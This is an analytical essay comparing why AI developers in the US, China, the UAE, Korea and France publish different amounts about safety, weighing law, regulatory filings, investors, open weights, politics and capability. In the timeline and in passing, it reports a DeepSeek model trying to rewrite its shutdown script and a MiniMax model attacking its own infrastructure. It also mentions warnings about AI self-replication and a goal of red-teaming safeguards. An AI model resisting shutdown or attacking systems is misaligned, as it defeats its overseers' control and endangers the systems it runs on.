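Comparing two versions word by word works well for small edits but badly for rewrites. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt, has two versions. The November version renumbers and reorders much of the August text, so a program would mark most of the opening pages as changed. The important changes are easier to find by comparing the contents lists, which show new sections on internal-use risk reports and a changelog. METR also strengthened its disclaimer. In August, it wrote that the example did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. In November,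 it wrote that it did not believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels.

When a framework has been rewritten, it is better to list every promise in the old version and look for each one in the new version. For NAVER, the list would include the three-month interval, the sixfold trigger and the rule against releasing high-risk systems. A search of version 2.0 takes a few minutes and finds none of them. Anthropic's list would be much longer, but the company keeps all the old versions in one place.

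Anthropic has also moved some of its plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it can revise more freely because it doesn't treat them as hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One such goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Readers can still see the original target and its date, so they can check whether the company met that goal or an easier one.

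## Why do transparency promises differ between and within countries?

The law explains some of the difference between countries. California now requires large developers to publish safety results, while China requires developers to send theirs to a regulator. But the law doesn't explain the differences within a country. Anthropic and xAI must both follow California's rules, but Anthropic publishes far more. Z.ai and DeepSeek answer to the same Chinese regulator, yet Z.ai described its safety practices to a foreign non-profit 17 months before DeepSeek published a policy.

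### Does private filing replace publication in China?

Chinese developers already give the CAC a safety assessment of each public chatbot, so they may see little reason to publish another. The Future of Life Institute suggests this could partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after they visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. They found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority, and already consider the rules a burden.

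Chinese companies may rarely publish their refusal scores because they already file them with the CAC, but this can't explain why they rarely publish tests for biological or cyber risks, which the filing rules don't ask for. The government probably doesn't have those test results either. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covered frontier risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to test for them, but Triolo sees little public evidence that it can demand a company's model before release.

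Companies under the same regulator also behave differently. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's surveys in 2025 and 2026, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud answered neither. Z.ai also let outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship, according to the institute's Winter 2025 index.

Some researchers at these companies apparently don't see filing as an adequate substitute for transparency. MEXC summarises a paper in which researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba call for leading AI firms to adopt independent verification and be more transparent. MEXC also describes China's filings as largely opaque. This account is second-hand, and researchers don't set company policy.

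### Did the law make US developers publish more?

The Future of Life Institute points out that five US companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the US and EU compliance deadlines approached. The documents' contents are better evidence than their timing that the laws shaped them. Anthropic's compliance framework cites California and EU law as the basis for its incident reporting, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the same laws.

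Meta is an even clearer case. In November 2025, it had no known commitment to notify a government about a dangerous model. By June 2026, Meta had said in the second version of its framework that it would regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use of its models and give the authorities a summary "as appropriate". SB 53 requires almost exactly that, so Meta very probably added the clause because of the law.

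The law can't explain how frameworks began, since Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 without any legal duty. It also hasn't made companies alike. In the institute's Winter 2025 index, Anthropic received an A- for information sharing and xAI a C. In the Summer 2026 index, five months after SB 53 took effect, they received a B+ and a D. The grades are an imperfect measure of the law's effect, partly because xAI lost credit when it stopped answering the survey, but they show no sign that the two companies are converging.

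SB 53 sets a minimum, and each company decides how far to go beyond it. Concern about AI doesn't seem to determine how far a company goes. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", yet the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. The gap is easier to explain by the fact that Anthropic has built up staff, a board process and a publication schedule for safety documents, while xAI has much less of this. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic built them and xAI did not.

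Regulation may prompt publication in China too. Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, reports that as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry, DeepSeek published a document describing how it filters training data and warning users about false answers and misuse. DeepSeek presented the document as a way to protect users' "right to know". This is consistent with Chinese companies publishing what their regulator cares about, which so far has meant explanations for users rather than tests for dangerous capabilities.

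### Foreign investors, customers and chips

G42 published a detailed framework in February 2025, when no UAE law required one, possibly because it needed American partners to trust it. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the companies made an agreement on security and responsible AI, backed by the US and UAE governments. G42 also needed US approval to buy the most advanced American chips. A framework that looked familiar to American officials, written with help from an American non-profit, would have been useful in dealing with both Microsoft and the US government.

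This is conjecture, since no public document shows that Microsoft or the US government asked G42 for a framework. The Commerce Department set its conditions for the chips nine months after G42 published its framework, and those conditions mainly concern chip security. G42 had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit, which is reason enough to publish one.

A rough comparison with other signatories suggests that dependence on foreign business is not enough to make a company publish a framework. Like G42, the Technology Innovation Institute is in Abu Dhabi, has relied on American chips, and made the same promise at Seoul, but METR's December 2025 list included no framework from it. In South Korea, Samsung has far more foreign customers than NAVER, yet NAVER published a framework and Samsung did not. A major American investor with a seat on the board might be enough, but G42 is the only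 example here.

Investors could also have opposite effects in different countries. Sarah Sun, who runs the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, argues that US companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money, while Chinese companies avoid publicity because a model that looks risky struggles with both regulators and investors. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, report this view alongside a *South China Morning Post* story that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks and kept the results private. The story relied on unnamed sources, but if it is right, at least some of the non-disclosure in China comes from companies that have run the tests.

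Sun's explanation fits Anthropic and the DeepSeek of 2025, but not xAI, which raised very large sums while publishing little. It also doesn't easily explain DeepSeek's new policy. Yicai, the outlet 刘 writes for, reported on 19 November 2026 that 31 investors in a DeepSeek funding round had become publicly known, and DeepSeek published its policy two weeks later. That timing is surprising if Chinese investors dislike talk of risk. Investors may have changed their minds, or they may find a risk policy reassuring and a bad test result alarming.

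According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories earn little at home from text models, and demand from abroad now drives their growth. Foreign customers should therefore matter more each year, yet Chinese developers still publish few safety results. Many foreign buyers may choose these models for their price and never ask for such results.

### Are open weights transparent enough?

DeepSeek argues that releasing weights improves transparency and strengthens society's defences, Yicai Global reports. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), said in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. A developer who believes this might reasonably see a safety report as optional, because anyone can download the model and test it.

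Among the nine companies the Future of Life Institute assessed, the strength of safety frameworks matches surprisingly well with whether companies keep their model weights private. In June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, all known for open-weight models, had no published framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had the strongest frameworks, keep the weights of their best models private. The pattern is not limited to one country, since Mistral is French and the other three companies without frameworks are Chinese.

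Companies that release model weights can still write safety frameworks. Meta published one in February 2025, when it was the best-known American developer of open models. NVIDIA also releases weights and has a framework, and G42's framework allows for open release. Keeping weights closed does not necessarily lead a company to disclose more elsewhere. xAI published little about Grok 4, whose weights it did not release at launch.

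The argument is also weak on its merits, because weights reveal little about matters such as how a developer obtained its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scored DeepSeek 0 on disclosing how it acquires data. DeepSeek no longer relies on weights alone, since it now promises a model card with every release.

Companies may also have chosen openness for other reasons and noticed only later that it helped transparency. Graylin and colleagues found that commercial considerations drove openness more than political ones did. Laboratory leaders told them that Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons. Alibaba's mix of open and closed models therefore offers a good test of whether it sees open weights as a substitute for safety reports. If it does, it should publish longer reports on its closed models.

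### Political limits on what companies can say

Chinese companies may also keep quiet because officials want them to. In 2025, the press reported that DeepSeek had been told not to speak to the media without approval. A company under such an instruction might hesitate to announce that its model had failed a safety test. But the instruction may not have covered technical documents, which DeepSeek kept publishing.

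The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* cites insiders who said DeepSeek's model developers had to hand in their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the state had imposed the rule. Officials in Zhejiang province were also screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes travel controls spreading further into the private sector. The authorities were reportedly worried about leaks of technical information, American purchases of Chinese technology, and the detention of executives abroad.

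Those worries aren't about safety reports, but they could indirectly discourage companies from publishing them, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into software is also technical information. DeepSeek's behaviour in 2025 is consistent with a wish to avoid attention. It signed the Chinese safety commitments in December 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety* notes that the company was conspicuously absent from a second, slightly expanded round the following July. Nobody outside DeepSeek seems to know whether officials advised it to stay away or it disliked the new text.

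A general ban on discussing danger would be hard to reconcile with what other Chinese companies have done. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, though no leader of the other eight companies in the index did. MiniMax announced that its own model had attacked its infrastructure, and a state newspaper praised the disclosure, as Ma's article shows. According to the Future of Life Institute, even DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks by late 2025.

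China's political climate may now favour disclosure. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke about keeping AI safe and controllable, and a leading safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Officials were also considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, which gave companies that wanted to keep releasing weights a good reason to show they could manage the risks themselves.

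### Do companies disclose more when a model looks dangerous?

Z.ai and DeepSeek both became more open in 2026 as their models became more capable. Z.ai's case links the two more convincingly because the dangerous capability, the delay in releasing the weights and the explanation for it all concern the same model. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its partners used the model to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, including flaws in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai then delayed the weights, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

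*DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (National Business Daily, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy also gives capability as a reason, stating that models have become much more capable and that a growing body of research suggests they could cause systemic harm. This is documentary support for the capability explanation, although a company would probably say this whatever its real motive. The order of events is less helpful because so much happened just before DeepSeek published its policy.

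| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Xi discusses AI safety at the Shanghai conference |
| 14 August | Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 18 November | OpenAI says it paused training of an internal model to meet safety standards |
| 19 November | Yicai reports on the investors in DeepSeek's funding round |
| Late November | Concordia AI reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script |
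| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its policy |

ChinaTechNews notes that the policy came out about a week after Concordia AI's test. The test, or the announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic, might have affected when DeepSeek published the policy, but DeepSeek probably began work well before late November because it also had to set up a committee to run it.

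Earlier cases fit less well. DeepSeek had a model that rivalled OpenAI's almost two years before it published its policy. During that time, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines, and singled out two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek reportedly tested for frontier risks in 2025, so concern about danger may have prompted it to test long before prompting it to publish. xAI released Grok 4, one of the strongest models of its time, without a model card. G42 and NAVER published frameworks although neither had a frontier model.

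Capability therefore seems to give companies something to disclose, and perhaps a reason to explain a delay. It doesn't reliably make them do it.

### Start-ups, platforms and listed companies

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, earns most of its money from apps. Z.ai mainly sells models to developers and businesses, who are more likely to read a model card. This could explain why Z.ai tells outsiders more about its models, but there is little evidence about ByteDance. TechNode reports that ByteDance has created a top-level department for AI data and safety under a former TikTok executive. The department grew out of a data team and its work includes data sourcing, cleaning and quality, which suggests that ByteDance treats safety partly as a question of what goes into its models. The report doesn't cover what ByteDance publishes, the Future of Life Institute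 doesn't grade the company, and the SemiAnalysis totals combine it with eight others.

Alibaba, a better-documented platform, doesn't support a division by company type. In the Summer 2026 index, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 overall and Z.ai scored 0.88, out of a maximum of 4.3. American companies don't divide neatly by type either. Anthropic and xAI are both young companies built around AI models, but they are near opposite ends of the index. Google and Meta are both large platforms, but Google DeepMind's grade for information sharing is much higher than Meta's.

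A stock-exchange listing might encourage disclosure, because listed companies must tell investors about serious risks to the business. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both disclosed dangerous capabilities later that year. However, Z.ai had answered the institute's survey before it listed, and Alibaba, which has been listed for much longer, still doesn't answer it. DeepSeek published its policy while raising money privately.

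State ownership may matter more. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation that depends on its status as a national champion. Such a company has less need to reassure foreign customers. They also report that Chinese companies planning to expand abroad often resist state investment because it can be a liability in foreign markets. These companies should be the most willing to publish, but nobody has yet compared their disclosures with those of state-backed rivals.

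### Is there a Western approach?

Western companies do not all approach transparency in the same way. Paris-based Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, but unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it had no published framework in June 2026. It received the lowest overall score of the nine companies in the index, and the Future of Life Institute also found that its leaders consistently play down the risks from frontier AI.

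Companies filing with regulators instead of publishing may explain the lack of public frameworks better in France than in China. Under the EU code, a company gives regulators its full framework and publishes a summary only if necessary. Mistral could therefore have sent the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen. If so, its regulator would know more about severe risks than the CAC learns from Chinese filings. But no public evidence shows that Mistral has done this, and it must do so only if its models count as posing systemic risk.

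Mistral also releases open weights and is behind the leaders in capability, so several explanations fit it equally well, though being Western isn't one of them. The three companies with high grades for information sharing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have more in common than geography. All three sell access to some of the world's most capable models, keep the weights private, and have leaders who have warned publicly about catastrophic risks.

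### What evidence would settle it?

Only the legal explanation rests on company documents that clearly tie a promise to its cause. Most of the other explanations rely on timing, or on statements by people with an interest in how the company looks. Interviews would help, but dated internal documents would be more reliable, because current employees in China may be unable to speak freely and employees anywhere may prefer a flattering account.

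| Explanation | Support so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing replaces publication | Conversations with Chinese laboratories | A complete filing, to see whether it contains severe-risk tests; interviews with staff who decide what to publish |
| Law | Compliance documents that cite the law | Drafts of frameworks from before and after SB 53 passed |
| Foreign partners | Timing; for investors, one expert's opinion | Microsoft's agreement with G42, US licence conditions, and G42's board minutes from 2024 |
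| Open weights | Public statements by DeepSeek and Z.ai's founder | A comparison of reports on open and closed models from the same company |
| Political limits | Press reports, mostly about travel and investment | The instruction to DeepSeek, or interviews with former communications staff |
| Capability | DeepSeek's stated reason; Z.ai's explanation of its delay | Dated test results and early drafts of DeepSeek's policy |
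| Company type | A few examples that point in different directions | Stock-exchange prospectuses and a count of published results by company |

Researchers could do some of this work without inside help. For example, they could count the safety results that xAI and Anthropic published with each model before and after 1 January 2026, using the same rules for both. If xAI's disclosures rose only to the legal minimum while Anthropic's stayed well above it, that would be much better evidence about the effect of SB 53 than the index grades.
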